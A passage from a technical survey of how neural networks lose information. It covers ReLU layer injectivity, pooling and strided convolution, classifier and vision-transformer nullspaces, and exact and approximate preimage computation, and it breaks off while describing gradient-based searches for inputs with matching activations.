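Xie proved that $\alpha_\star$ is at least 4 and below 7. For the lower bound, take any set of slightly fewer than $2d$ units. There is almost always a direction in which all of them are inactive. The choice of direction does not depend on the other units, so about half of those are active. This leaves about $(m - 2d)/2$ active units, which is fewer than $d$ when $m$ is below $4d$. For the upper bound, Xie evaluated the formula for one particular hierarchy of angles, using exact arithmetic to control rounding errors. Numerical searches over progressively deeper hierarchies gave estimated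 upper bounds of 6.7157 with one level, 6.7004 with two and 6.6981 with sixteen. These values support the prediction of 6.698 but do not rule out a smaller $\alpha_\star$.

### A random layer four times as wide as its input

Many transformers, the networks used for language models, contain layers with four units per input. If such a layer had ReLU units, Gaussian weights and no biases, it would almost certainly merge some inputs, because 4 is well below the estimated threshold of 6.698. The proved bounds don't quite establish this, since they allow the threshold to be exactly 4. A physics argument that Maillard and colleagues describe as non-rigorous puts the threshold above 5.32.

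Typical inputs to this layer do not collide with any others. With 1,000 inputs and 4,000 units, a fixed input activates about 2,000 units, with a standard deviation of 32. Its preimage can contain a second point only if fewer than 1,000 units are active, and the probability of this is below $10^{-217}$ by a standard bound on sums of independent events. Even an input equal to the negative of the average weight row activates about 1,230 units, so finding a collision takes a more careful search.

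This argument assumes that the input is independent of the weights, which is no longer true after training. The MNIST network discussed in the previous section had 3,500 first-layer units, or about 4.5 per pixel. With random weights and no biases, about half of them, or 1,750, would be active on any given digit. In the trained network, many test images activated fewer than half that number, often too few to bound the preimage. Typical inputs can therefore have large preimages in a trained layer, even when a layer of the same width with random weights would avoid them.

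### Biases and bounded inputs

Trained layers also have biases, and their inputs usually lie in a bounded range. Haider and colleagues show that the spanning condition also holds for layers with biases when it is stated in terms of the full pre-activations $a_i \cdot x + b_i$. A layer with biases still needs at least two units per input dimension to lose no information on the whole input space, because far from the origin the biases are negligible compared with $a_i \cdot x$.

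Puthawala and colleagues propose a simpler test for injectivity, which keeps only the units whose biases are zero or positive and removes those biases. If the resulting layer is injective, so is the original. The converse, which they also state, is false. For example, a layer with one input $x$ and two units with pre-activations $x + 1$ and $-x - ½$ is injective, because the first unit determines every $x$ above −1 and the second determines the rest. The test keeps only the first unit, which without its bias maps all negative inputs to zero.

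On a bounded set, biases can make a much narrower layer injective. Suppose that every row has length 1 and every input lies within distance $r$ of the origin. Then $a_i \cdot x$ is at least $-r$, so biases of $r$ or more keep every pre-activation at zero or above. ReLU leaves these values unchanged, so $d$ units with independent rows are enough. Bounding the inputs does not help without biases, because a layer without biases that merges two inputs also merges scaled-down copies of them, however close to the origin.

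Smaller biases can also be enough. Haider and colleagues give the example of three rows of length 1 in the plane at angles of 120° to each other. With biases of ½, this layer is injective on the disc of radius 1, although it has only 1.5 units per input. The three products $a_i \cdot x$ always add up to zero, so if two of them were below −½, the third would exceed 1, which is impossible inside the disc. At least two pre-activations are therefore zero or positive at every point of the disc, and any two of the rows span the plane.

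Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2023), in *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction*, turned this idea into a general test for layers with omnidirectional rows, scaled to length 1:

1. Compute the convex hull of the rows and list its facets, which are its flat outer faces. The rows at the corners of each facet span the input space.
2. Extend each facet into a cone from the origin. Together the cones cover every direction, so each input lies in at least one of them.
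3. For each unit, find the smallest value of $a_i \cdot x$ over the ball of allowed inputs, within the cones of the facets that have row $a_i$ as a corner. Reversing the sign gives the bias that keeps the unit's pre-activation at zero or above throughout those cones.

If every actual bias is at least this large, the layer is injective on the ball. In the example with three rows, the facets are the sides of a triangle, and the method gives the correct bias of ½. For twelve rows at the corners of a regular icosahedron, neighbouring rows form acute angles, and zero biases suffice. The test can miss injective layers, especially if the facets differ greatly in size. Computing the convex hull is also infeasible in high dimensions.

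Haider and colleagues (2024) added a test based on sampling. It draws inputs from the allowed set, records the biases that would keep enough units active at each one, and corrects for the gaps between samples. They used 500,000 samples per setting to test random layers with 2 to 30 inputs and up to 150 units. Without biases, the layers changed from non-injective to injective at about 6.7 units per input. Random biases blurred this boundary. The agreement with the predicted threshold is only modest evidence, because they chose the size of the correction by experiment. The number of samples needed to fill the gaps also grows exponentially with the dimension, so the test is most useful for inputs close to the actual data.

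### From one layer to a network

A chain of injective layers is injective, but a network can also be injective when some of its layers are not, as long as those layers never receive two vectors they would merge. Puthawala and colleagues give an example in which an injective ReLU layer is followed by a second ReLU layer with an identity weight matrix. The network is injective even though its second layer has one unit per input instead of two.

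This greatly reduces the necessary width. If every layer had to be injective on its whole input space, the width would at least double with each layer, and the tenth layer would need more than a thousand times as many units as there are inputs. But the outputs of an injective first layer form a surface with only $d$ dimensions, however many units the layer has. Differences between pairs of points on this surface have at most $2d$ degrees of freedom. Puthawala and colleagues use this to prove that a random linear projection to $2d + 1$ or more dimensions almost surely keeps all the points distinct. A network can therefore widen and narrow repeatedly and still be injective.

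Networks whose layers all have random Gaussian weights can also preserve all information if the layers are wide enough. Applying the bound of 7.65 separately at each layer would require the width to grow exponentially with depth, but Maillard and colleagues cite proofs that a width proportional to $d\,L \log L$ at layer $L$ is enough. The exact threshold for several random layers remains unknown.

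## What subsampling, pooling and the final projection discard

Image classifiers also lose information in steps other than ReLU. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* lists subsampling alongside ReLU as a reason different inputs produce the same activations. Most classifiers shrink the image as it passes through the layers, which reduces computation and makes the output less sensitive to an object's exact position. At the end, they project what remains onto one score per class.

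### Three ways to shrink a 2 × 2 window

A simple way to halve an image's width and height is to divide it into 2 × 2 windows and replace each window with one number. Suppose a window holds the values $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and its output is 5.

| Operation | Condition | Preimage of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first value | a = 5 | a flat three-dimensional space, with b, c and d free |
| Take the average | a + b + c + d = 20 | a flat three-dimensional space, tilted relative to the axes |
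| Take the maximum | the largest value is 5 | four three-dimensional pieces: in each, one value equals 5 and the others are at most 5 |

Subsampling, average pooling and max pooling each reduce the four values in a 2 × 2 window to one, which loses three dimensions. Subsampling and average pooling are linear, so the directions in which the input can change without affecting the output are the same at every input. For max pooling, these directions depend on which value is the largest. The windows with a maximum of 5, for example, form four pieces, one for each position that can hold the 5. These pieces meet where two or more values equal 5, and together they are not convex. Both (5, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 5, 1, 1) have a maximum of 5, but the point halfway between them, (3, 3, 1, 1), has a maximum of 3. Blending two images with the same activations can therefore fail to preserve those activations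 under max pooling, although it always works for a single ReLU layer. A 4 × 4 image has four windows, so the preimage of its pooled output can have up to 4⁴ = 256 pieces.

Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013), in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations*, call the position of the maximum a *switch*. As long as the switches stay the same, max pooling keeps the value at a fixed position in each window. A ReLU network with max pooling is therefore still affine on each region where all inputs share the same switches and active units.

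If pooling follows ReLU, the window contains no negative values. The preimage of a maximum of 5 consists of four cubes with side length 5, and the preimage of an average of 5 is a tetrahedron. Both are bounded, but if subsampling keeps only the first value, the other three can still be arbitrarily large. If max or average pooling outputs 0, all four values must be zero.

### Strided convolution and lossless downsampling

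Many networks instead shrink the image with a convolution, which computes a weighted sum at each position of a small grid of weights, the kernel. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) writes this as a matrix in which each row corresponds to one position of the kernel. For a 3 × 3 kernel and a 4 × 4 image, each row contains seven zeros and the same nine weights in different places. The kernel fits into the image in four positions, so the matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns, and its nullspace has at least 12 dimensions.

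*Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography* (Li and Short, 2024) does the same count for a 28 × 28 image of a digit. A 3 × 3 kernel has 26 × 26 positions, so it usually leaves 784 − 676 = 108 free directions. Padding the image with a border of zeros gives 28 × 28 outputs and usually leaves none. A layer with several kernels loses only the directions that all of them lose, and Li and Short consider it unlikely that six kernels would share any.

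The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. A stride of 2 skips every second position in both directions, which removes three quarters of the matrix's rows. With padding, one kernel then gives 14 × 14 = 196 outputs for the digit and loses at least 588 dimensions. Four kernels give 784 outputs and lose nothing if the combined matrix is invertible. Four copies of the same kernel would not help, because they would repeat the same 196 equations.

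A layer with a stride of 2 preserves the number of values only if it has four times as many channels (separate grids of values) in its output as in its input. If the channels only double, the layer outputs half as many values as it receives. The simplest lossless version moves the four values of each 2 × 2 window into four channels at one position. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016) calls this a squeezing operation. It is a convolution with stride 2 and four 2 × 2 kernels, each with a 1 in a different corner and 0s elsewhere.

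Jacobsen and colleagues used this rearrangement in i-RevNet to replace the max pooling and strides that made an earlier design, RevNet, non-invertible. In the version with no extra dimensions, a 224 × 224 image with 3 channels becomes a 112 × 112 grid with 12 channels, and eventually a 7 × 7 grid with 3,072, with every stage holding 150,528 values. The additional channels made training take about a third longer than for RevNet. For three-dimensional data such as medical scans, each halving of the resolution requires eight times as many channels, which soon becomes impractical. *iUNets* (2020) therefore sends only some of the channels through each further downsampling step and sets the rest aside for later.

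### Recovering a signal from pooled features

Pooling can also preserve everything about a signal except its overall sign, if the layer first expands the signal enough. Bruna and colleagues study layers that multiply an input with $N$ dimensions by a matrix, divide the results into $K$ pools, and output one number per pool. This number is the sum of the absolute values in the pool (average pooling, up to a constant), the square root of the sum of squares, or the largest absolute value (max pooling). All three discard signs, so $x$ and $-x$ always give the same output.

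For random Gaussian weights, they prove that the pooled values determine the input up to its sign, with probability 1, in the following cases:

- $K \ge 4N$ for sums of absolute values and for maxima;
- $K \ge 2N - 1$ for sums of squares.

This result does not depend on the number of units in each pool, but that number affects how much a small error in the pooled values can distort the recovered input. For a 784-pixel digit, max pooling would need 3,136 pools.

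The bound for max pooling follows from counting equations. Suppose that $x$ and $x'$ give the same $4N$ maxima. Their switches either agree in at least $2N$ pools or differ in at least $2N$ pools. If $2N$ switches agree, each corresponding weight row $f$ satisfies $|f \cdot x| = |f \cdot x'|$, so it is orthogonal to either $x - x'$ or $x + x'$. At least $N$ rows are orthogonal to the same one of these vectors. Since $N$ random rows span the space, that vector is zero, and $x' = x$ or $x' = -x$. If $2N$ switches differ, the maxima give $2N$ independent linear equations in the $2N$ combined coordinates of $x$ and $x'$, and the only solution is zero for both.

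The theorem covers every possible input, and real data can be much easier to recover. Bruna and colleagues reduced MNIST digits to 100 numbers each and tried to reconstruct them from pools of two units. Their algorithm started with a guess based on the ten training digits with the most similar pooled values, then repeatedly adjusted it to match the pools. It reconstructed the digits exactly from 130 pooled values, although the theorem requires at least 199. With the same 130 values, a standard method that did not use training data produced reconstructions whose average squared cosine with the true digits was only 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match.

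These results give little information about a particular trained network. Its weights are not random, and the theorem for random weights does not cover pooling after ReLU. Ordinary 2 × 2 pooling applied directly to an image also has only $N/4$ outputs, far fewer than the theorem requires. Bruna and colleagues say their work gives little direct help to someone designing a network.

### Counting the free directions of an ImageNet classifier

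Whatever happens in the middle layers, a classifier with far fewer logits than inputs has large preimages. Inside a linear region $P$, the logits are

$$F(x) = A_P x + b_P,$$

where, as Behrmann and colleagues explain, $A_P$ is the product of the layers' weight matrices after setting the rows of inactive units to zero. For an ImageNet classifier with 150,528 input values and 1,000 logits, this matrix has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Its nullspace therefore has at least 150,528 − 1,000 = 149,528 dimensions. An input can move in any of these directions without changing a single logit until it reaches the edge of the region.

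Counting dimensions the same way at earlier stages shows where a classifier must lose them. ResNet-50's last convolutional stage outputs a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels. The network then averages each channel over the grid and projects the 2,048 averages onto the classes.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Number of values | Free directions, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Last grid | 100,352 | 50,176 |
| After averaging | 2,048 | 148,480 |
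| Logits | 1,000 | 149,528 |
| Probabilities | 1,000, adding up to 1 | 149,529 |

About two thirds of this unavoidable loss comes from averaging. The final projection discards only another 1,048 dimensions. The output layer of a typical language model need not discard any, because it has more outputs than inputs. These numbers are lower bounds, since inactive ReLU units can remove many more dimensions. They also apply to i-RevNet's logits, because i-RevNet ends with the same averaging and projection.

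The extra direction in the last row comes from softmax, which gives the same probabilities when all the logits rise by the same amount. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace this direction back to the 2,048 features before the projection. If $W$ is the final weight matrix, $W^\dagger$ its pseudoinverse and $\mathbf{1}$ a vector of ones, then moving the features along

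$$p = W^\dagger \mathbf{1}$$

raises every logit equally. In a trained ResNet-50, $p$ almost exactly matches the direction that $W$ shrinks the most without mapping it to zero. Zöngür and colleagues believe that this develops during training because the loss does not depend on that direction.

### Nullspaces that apply to every image

The free directions of a linear region usually change at its edge, but a direction in the nullspace of the first layer's weights is free for every input and over any distance. Li and Short used this to hide one digit inside another. The first layer of their network reduced 784 pixels to 32 units, which left a nullspace of 752 dimensions. They combined the part of a cover digit that lay in the nullspace with a fifth of the hidden digit's perpendicular part. The combined image looked like the cover digit, but the network confidently predicted the hidden one. The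 image produced exactly the same activations as the hidden digit at a fifth of its original strength, and Li and Short had trained the network to recognise digits scaled this way.

Vision transformers can have such a nullspace too. They cut an image into square patches and multiply the values in each patch by the same matrix to produce a vector called the patch embedding. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colours has 768 values. In the smallest common model, ViT-tiny, the embedding has 192, so each patch has 576 free directions. A 224 × 224 image has 196 patches and therefore 112,896 free directions, which is three quarters of its input dimensions.

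Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, computed the nullspaces of several pretrained models:

| Model | Patch size | Values per patch | Embedding size | Nullspace dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny | 16 × 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-small | 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
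| ViT-base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

The information loss depends on the patch size and the embedding size, so it does not occur in every vision transformer. ViT-large with small patches, for example, has no nullspace at this layer.

### Fine-tuning on an approximate nullspace

Liu and colleagues then asked whether the later, nonlinear layers have something similar. They looked for a single noise vector that one can add to the patch embeddings of any image with little effect on the predicted probabilities. If the average change is at most ε, the vector belongs to what they call the ε-approximate nullspace. They tried to enlarge this set by fine-tuning, in 20 rounds of two steps:

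1. Start with large random noise and adjust it by gradient descent until the average change in the probabilities falls below 0.03.
2. Train the model for 40 steps to classify images correctly both with and without this noise.

The training steps used only about 10% of the ImageNet training images, but with the search for noise included, the whole procedure took about as much compute as eight ordinary passes through the data. The following results are for ViT-small. All are accuracies in per cent except the corruption error, which is measured on images with added blur, noise or weather effects and is better when lower.

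| Fine-tuning | Original test images | One-step attack | New test images | Sketches | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 13.8 | 62.5 | 14.3 | 71.1 |
| Nullspace noise | 77.5 | 26.0 | 66.5 | 25.7 | 56.0 |
| Gaussian noise | – | 23.2 | 62.2 | 14.8 | 54.7 |
| Adversarial training | 70.5 | 39.4 | 58.9 | 21.4 | 81.7 |

Nullspace noise improved every result, but Gaussian noise gave nearly the same accuracy under attack and a slightly lower corruption error. Nullspace noise had its clearest advantage on new test images and sketches, where Gaussian noise barely helped. Adversarial training, which trains on images altered to cause errors, gave much better protection against the one-step attack. That attack is weak because it changes each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. Under a stronger attack, the model fine-tuned on nullspace noise classified only 9.4% of images correctly.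 In a larger model that had already undergone a form of adversarial training, fine-tuning on nullspace noise raised the average score over all the tests only from 43.4 to 43.6.

The study does not establish that a larger nullspace causes robustness. During fine-tuning, the model tolerated increasingly large noise vectors while its robustness scores rose, but better training in general could explain both. The length of one noise vector also does not measure how many directions the model tolerates. The exact nullspace of the patch embedding is an even less likely explanation, because at either patch size it is smaller in ViT-base than in ViT-small, yet ViT-base was the more robust model before fine-tuning. All the tests used changes that should leave the label the same, so they could not show whether the fine-tuned model had also become insensitive to changes that should alter its answer.

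### Whether the lost directions matter

A dimension count gives the number of lost directions but not how much they matter for the task. Real images may hardly vary along some of them, while others may carry information that doesn't help identify the object but is useful for something else.

The discarded information can help detect images unlike anything in the training data. *ViM* (2022) argues that detectors based only on logits are limited because the final projection has already removed relevant information. Zöngür and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 by comparing the features of new images with those of training images. They measured how often the comparison ranked a familiar image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one, where chance is 50%. For images very different from the training data, the part of the features in the projection's nullspace scored 92.2% on its own, compared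 with 87.8% for the full features. For images closer to the training data, the nullspace part scored 66.4% and the full features 71.8%.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, split the features differently, removing only the component along the predicted class's weight vector. The remainder tended to point in a similar direction across familiar images of the same class, but not across unfamiliar ones. It has no effect on the predicted class's logit, but it can change the logits of the other classes, and so the prediction. The paper's description of the remainder as everything the classifier discards therefore overstates the loss.

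## How preimages grow and change shape with depth

In a deep network, each layer can merge inputs that earlier layers kept apart. The nullspace of the network's combined matrix describes these merged inputs only within one linear region. At the edge of the region, the matrix changes, and the preimage can bend or branch.

### Within one linear region

Behrmann and colleagues write the matrix $A_P$ from the previous section as

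$$A_P = A^L D^{L-1} A^{L-1} \cdots D^1 A^1.$$

Here $D^l$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit of layer $l$ and a 0 for each inactive one.

The rank of $A_P$ is the number of independent directions in which the output can change, and the rank of a product never exceeds that of any factor. The rank of $D^l$ is the number of active units in layer $l$, so the rank of $A_P$ is at most the smallest number of active units in any layer. If a 784-pixel image of a digit activates only 30 units in some layer, the logits respond to at most 30 independent directions of input change, and at least 754 leave them unchanged.

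The product can also have a lower rank than every factor. For example, the weight matrix of the earlier three-unit layer, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), has rank 2, and the row (1, 1, 1), which adds up three numbers, has rank 1. Their product is (0, 0), which has rank 0, because the three pre-activations always sum to zero.

### A hexagon from three units

With ReLU between the two steps, the sum no longer cancels. The network then has one logit,

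$$F(x) = \text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2).$$

To find the inputs with a logit of 2, one can solve a separate linear equation for each pattern of active units.

| Active units | Logit | Inputs with logit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ | segment from (2, −2) to (2, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | x₁ + x₂ | segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2) |
| 2 | x₂ | segment from (0, 2) to (−2, 2) |
| 2 and 3 | −x₁ | segment from (−2, 2) to (−2, 0) |
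| 3 | −x₁ − x₂ | segment from (−2, 0) to (0, −2) |
| 1 and 3 | −x₂ | segment from (0, −2) to (2, −2) |

The six segments form the outline of a hexagon. The first is the layer preimage of (2, 0, 0) from the earlier example. Each side with a single active unit is a layer preimage, because ReLU maps all its points to one activation vector. On the other three sides the activations vary, for instance from (2, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0), and only the final sum gives them the same value.

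The outline is not convex, unlike the preimage of a single ReLU layer. The inputs (2, −1) and (−2, 1) both have a logit of 2, but their midpoint, the origin, has a logit of 0.

Carlsson uses chains of two-unit layers to show how preimages grow with depth. In the simplest chain, each layer only adds a bias to its two inputs and applies ReLU. If every bias is −1 and the original inputs are not negative, the inputs that produce (0, 0) after one layer fill a square with sides of length 1. The sides have length 3 after three layers and length 6 after six. However, with more varied weights, a later layer may be linear on part of the plane and merge nothing there. Carlsson describes such layers as wasted in that part.

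### Exact computation by working backwards

*The inverse problem for neural networks* computes a complete preimage by starting with a set of outputs and pulling it back through one layer at a time. Suppose the set consists of all $y$ with $Cy \le d$. For an affine step $y = Wx + b$, substitution gives

$$CWx \le d - Cb,$$

so one polytope remains one polytope. For a ReLU step with $n$ units, the algorithm goes through all $2^n$ patterns of active units. An active unit keeps its value, while an inactive one must have an activation of zero and can have any pre-activation up to zero. Each pattern contributes at most one polytope, and the algorithm carries all of them back to the previous layer.

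For the hexagon, the starting set is the plane $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 = 2$ in the space of activations. The pattern with no active units contributes nothing, since its activations add up to 0. The other seven patterns each give a piece in the space of pre-activations. Pulling these back through the weights eliminates the piece with three active units, because no input produces pre-activations that add up to 2. Six pieces remain, one for each side of the hexagon.

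A network with $k$ layers of $n$ ReLU units can produce up to $2^{kn}$ pieces. For ten layers of 100 units, this limit is about $10^{301}$. *The inverse problem for neural networks* reports that most of the pieces are empty in networks with wide layers, but an exact algorithm still has to rule them out. *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Nancy, Maillet and Barbier, 2022) derives explicit formulas for the preimage, but its method also requires solving up to $2^M$ systems for a layer of $M$ units. The paper concludes that the exact method is impractical for large networks.

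Some networks do have that many pieces. Vallin and colleagues studied networks with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $d$ units and a single output. Except for special choices of weights, the set where the output is zero has exactly $2^d - 2^m$ flat pieces, where $m$ is the number of hidden units whose output weight has the same sign as the final bias. With 30 inputs and $m = 15$, there are more than a billion pieces, so no algorithm can list them all quickly, even though the network's formula is short.

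Exact computation is still useful for tiny networks. *The inverse problem for neural networks* describes one with two hidden layers of three units, trained to approximate $x^2/20$ for inputs between −20 and 20. The preimage of all outputs up to zero is empty, which proves that the network never outputs a negative number. The outputs from 100 to 105 lie far outside the training range. The true function reaches these values at about ±45. The network's preimage also has one interval on each side of zero, but the intervals are too far out and not symmetric, running from −80.9 to −77.4 and from 68.5 to 71.5.

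### Bounding the preimage of a set of outputs

Many practical questions concern a set of outputs, such as all logit vectors in which one class has the highest logit. Researchers approximate the preimage of such a set with simpler sets that lie inside the preimage or contain it. An inner approximation contains only inputs that produce the desired outputs but may miss some of them, while an outer approximation contains all of these inputs but may include others.

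The three-unit network shows how both work. Let each input range from −3 to 3, and consider all inputs with a logit of at least 2. These fill the part of the square outside the hexagon. The square has an area of 36 and the hexagon has an area of 12, so this region has an area of 24.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, build inner and outer approximations from linear bounds on each unit. If a unit's pre-activation $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, then

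$$\alpha z \le \text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Combining such bounds through the layers gives linear bounds on the logits. In the example, choosing $\alpha = 1$ for the first two units and 0 for the third gives $F(x) \ge x_1 + x_2$. Every input in the square with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 2$ is therefore certain to belong to the preimage. These inputs form a triangle with an area of 8, a third of the true preimage.

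The next step splits the square by whether the third unit is active. Where it is inactive, the first triangle remains valid. Where it is active, the logit is at least $-x_1 - x_2$, which adds a second triangle of the same size and raises the coverage to two thirds. Splitting on the other two units as well would give the exact preimage but would require more polytopes. PREMAP chooses the splits and the values of $\alpha$ to gain as much volume as possible, and it can stop at any time with a valid answer.

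In a parking task with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten units, an exact method by Matoba and Fleuret took 53 minutes on average and produced 13 polytopes. PREMAP covered about 95% of the preimage with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds. Zhang and colleagues then applied PREMAP to an MNIST classifier with six layers of 100 units. For a given digit, they allowed either a small change to every pixel or any change within a small patch, and looked for the altered images that the network still classified correctly.

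| Allowed change | Polytopes | Share of the preimage covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by up to 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 s |
| Every pixel by up to 0.07 | 40 | 76% | 29 s |
| Every pixel by up to 0.08 | 290 | 75% | 218 s |
| Every pixel by up to 0.09 | 563 | 75% | 366 s |
| 3 × 3 patch in the centre | 1 | 100% | 3 s |
| 4 × 4 patch in the centre | 678 | 43% | 514 s |

The method missed its target of 75% coverage for the larger patch. The polytopes are guaranteed to be correct, but the coverage figures are estimates from random samples. All the results also concern the neighbourhood of one image, so they don't include distant images in the same preimage, such as the 6 that shared its activations with a 3.

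Where to split depends on the number of inputs. For a cart-balancing task with four inputs, splitting the input ranges took three polytopes, while splitting on units took 106, because one cut through the input space can fix the state of many units at once. With hundreds of pixels there are too many ranges to cut, so splitting on units works better. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) improved the choice of units and tightened the bounds after each split. The improved method was at least ten times faster on control tasks. It also handled convolutional networks on 32 × 32 images with patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, and finished about three times as many of the non-trivial patch problems within the time limit.

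In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) focus on outer approximations. For a chosen direction $c$, their algorithm INVPROP computes a lower bound on $c \cdot x$ over all inputs $x$ with the desired outputs. Each bound gives a half-space that contains the preimage, and intersecting several of these gives a convex outer approximation. INVPROP also uses the output condition to narrow the range of every hidden unit. Since each range affects the others, it repeats this step until the bounds stop improving.

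A convex set can fit a preimage poorly even if every bound is perfect. In the three-unit example, all four corners of the square belong to the preimage, so the smallest convex set that contains it is the entire square, which has 1.5 times the area of the preimage. Using a separate convex set in each quadrant reduces the total area from 36 to 28, or 1.17 times the true area. Kotha and colleagues saw the same effect in a small network trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Their outer approximation was 4.39 times as large as the preimage before they split the input space into quadrants and 1.14 times as large afterwards.

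For a simple controller followed over ten time steps, INVPROP's approximation was 1.46 times the size of the preimage, compared with about 4,000 times for an earlier method. The largest network Kotha and colleagues tested was an object detector with 167,000 units and 8,112 inputs, but the task was only to prove that a certain preimage was empty, meaning that no image within a small region led to an error. Of 116 difficult cases, the existing verifier proved 48 within five minutes, and adding INVPROP solved six more. They expect their method to work best with box-shaped approximations when there are many inputs. The networks for which one can prove a statement about a preimage are therefore much larger than those for which one can describe its shape.

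Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, give up certainty to gain speed. They point out that exact enumeration is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Their method uses decision trees to propose boxes of inputs, then tests random points in each box. If

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}$$

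points all have the desired output, at least a fraction $R$ of the box does too, with confidence $1 - \delta$. For 99% of the box and 99% confidence, 459 points are enough, whatever the number of inputs. But the remaining 1% can contain exactly the rare inputs that a safety analysis is meant to find.

Methods that measure volume are also unsuited to a single logit vector, because its preimage usually has zero volume. The hexagon's outline, for example, has zero area. Allowing the logit to range from 1.9 to 2.1 turns the outline into a band that has area, but the band also contains inputs whose logits are only close to 2.

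### Directions that barely change the output

Within a linear region, singular values measure how close the network comes to an exact invariance. Each singular value $\sigma$ of $A_P$ belongs to an input direction, and moving the input a distance $t$ in that direction changes the output by $\sigma t$, as long as the input stays in the region. If $\sigma$ is zero, the output doesn't change. If $\sigma$ is 0.001, moving the input by 100 changes the output by only 0.1. Such a small singular value makes the inverse unstable even when it exists, because an error of 0.1 in the output could shift the reconstructed input by 100.

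ReLU can create such directions by switching off a single unit. Consider a layer with two inputs whose weight matrix has rows (1, 0), (1, 0.01) and (0, 1). The following table shows the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one and is high when the inverse is unstable.

| Active rows | Smallest non-zero singular value | Condition number | Free directions |
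|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) | 0.007 | 200 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the third unit switches off, the other two still determine the input, but vertical movements barely affect them. If the second unit also switches off, vertical movements have no effect at all, and the condition number falls to 1 because it excludes zero singular values. Behrmann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and invariance. A good condition number can therefore mean that the layer has discarded information.

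They measured both effects in two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Each network had six convolutional layers, two of them with a stride of 2, and no pooling or skip connections. For 50 test images, they computed the matrix that maps the input to each layer and took the median of each singular value.

In the wider network, which had 32 or 64 channels per layer, the largest singular value grew over the layers while the small ones shrank considerably, so deeper activations were more sensitive to some changes in the image and less sensitive to others. The sixth layer had far fewer non-zero singular values than the earlier ones because of its stride and its inactive units. Its inverse would be more stable, but the image could change in many more directions without affecting the layer's activations. In the thinner network, which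 had 16 or 32 channels per layer, this drop began at the fifth layer, where the smallest singular values disappeared and the condition number fell.

ReLU itself had only a slight effect on the singular values in the two layers of the wider network that they examined. They had proved that the smallest non-zero singular value must be small if an inactive unit's row is nearly orthogonal to all the remaining rows, as in the example above. In the trained network, however, the upper bound from this result was about 6, which was uninformative because even the largest singular value was below 2.5. One image left 5,120 units active in the fourth layer, and each inactive unit resembled some of them. The thinner network had fewer units, and ReLU had a stronger effect in its second layer.

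A later layer cannot reliably repair the instability. Its weights might enlarge a difference that has become too small in one linear region, but they also act on every other region, where the small differences lie in other directions. Even weight matrices that preserve all lengths do not solve the problem, because ReLU removes some of their rows and the remaining rows no longer preserve all lengths.

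### Leaky ReLU and the unstable inverse

Leaky ReLU avoids exact collisions at the nonlinearity because it shrinks negative pre-activations instead of setting them to zero. Nancy and colleagues undo it by dividing negative activations by the slope, the factor that shrank them. With a slope of 0.01, the pre-activations −5 and −1 become −0.05 and −0.01, which are still distinct, but an error of 0.001 in a negative activation becomes an error of 0.1 in the reconstructed pre-activation.

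The difference between two inputs can shrink further with each layer. If it falls on the negative side in five successive layers, and the weights between them leave its size unchanged, it shrinks by a factor of $100^5 = 10^{10}$. 32-bit floating-point numbers hold only about seven significant digits, so when the next layer adds this difference to values of normal size, rounding can erase it. The computer may then produce identical activations for both inputs even though the mathematical function is injective.

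Leaky ReLU also does not stop later steps from merging inputs. With a slope of 0.01, the three-unit layer becomes injective, so the inputs (2, 0) and (2, −1) no longer share activations. But because the three pre-activations sum to zero, the new logit is exactly 0.99 times the old one at every input. The inputs with a logit of 2 still form a hexagon, about 1% larger than before.

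## Searching trained networks for inputs with matching activations

Computing the complete preimage is infeasible for a large image classifier, but searching for individual members requires only gradients. The search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image's pixels until its activations are close to those of a reference image.

### Minimising the distance between activations

Let $x_0$ be the reference image and $F_l$ the network up to layer $l$. Mahendran and Vedaldi minimise

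$$\frac{\|F_l(x) - F_l(x_0)\|^2}{\|F_l(x_0)\|^2} + \lambda R(x).$$

The first term measures the mismatch between the activations. The second is the image prior, a penalty on images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The search starts from random noise and uses backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients for training, to compute the gradient of this sum with respect to each pixel. It then adjusts the pixels to reduce the sum, and repeats these steps until the sum stops falling.

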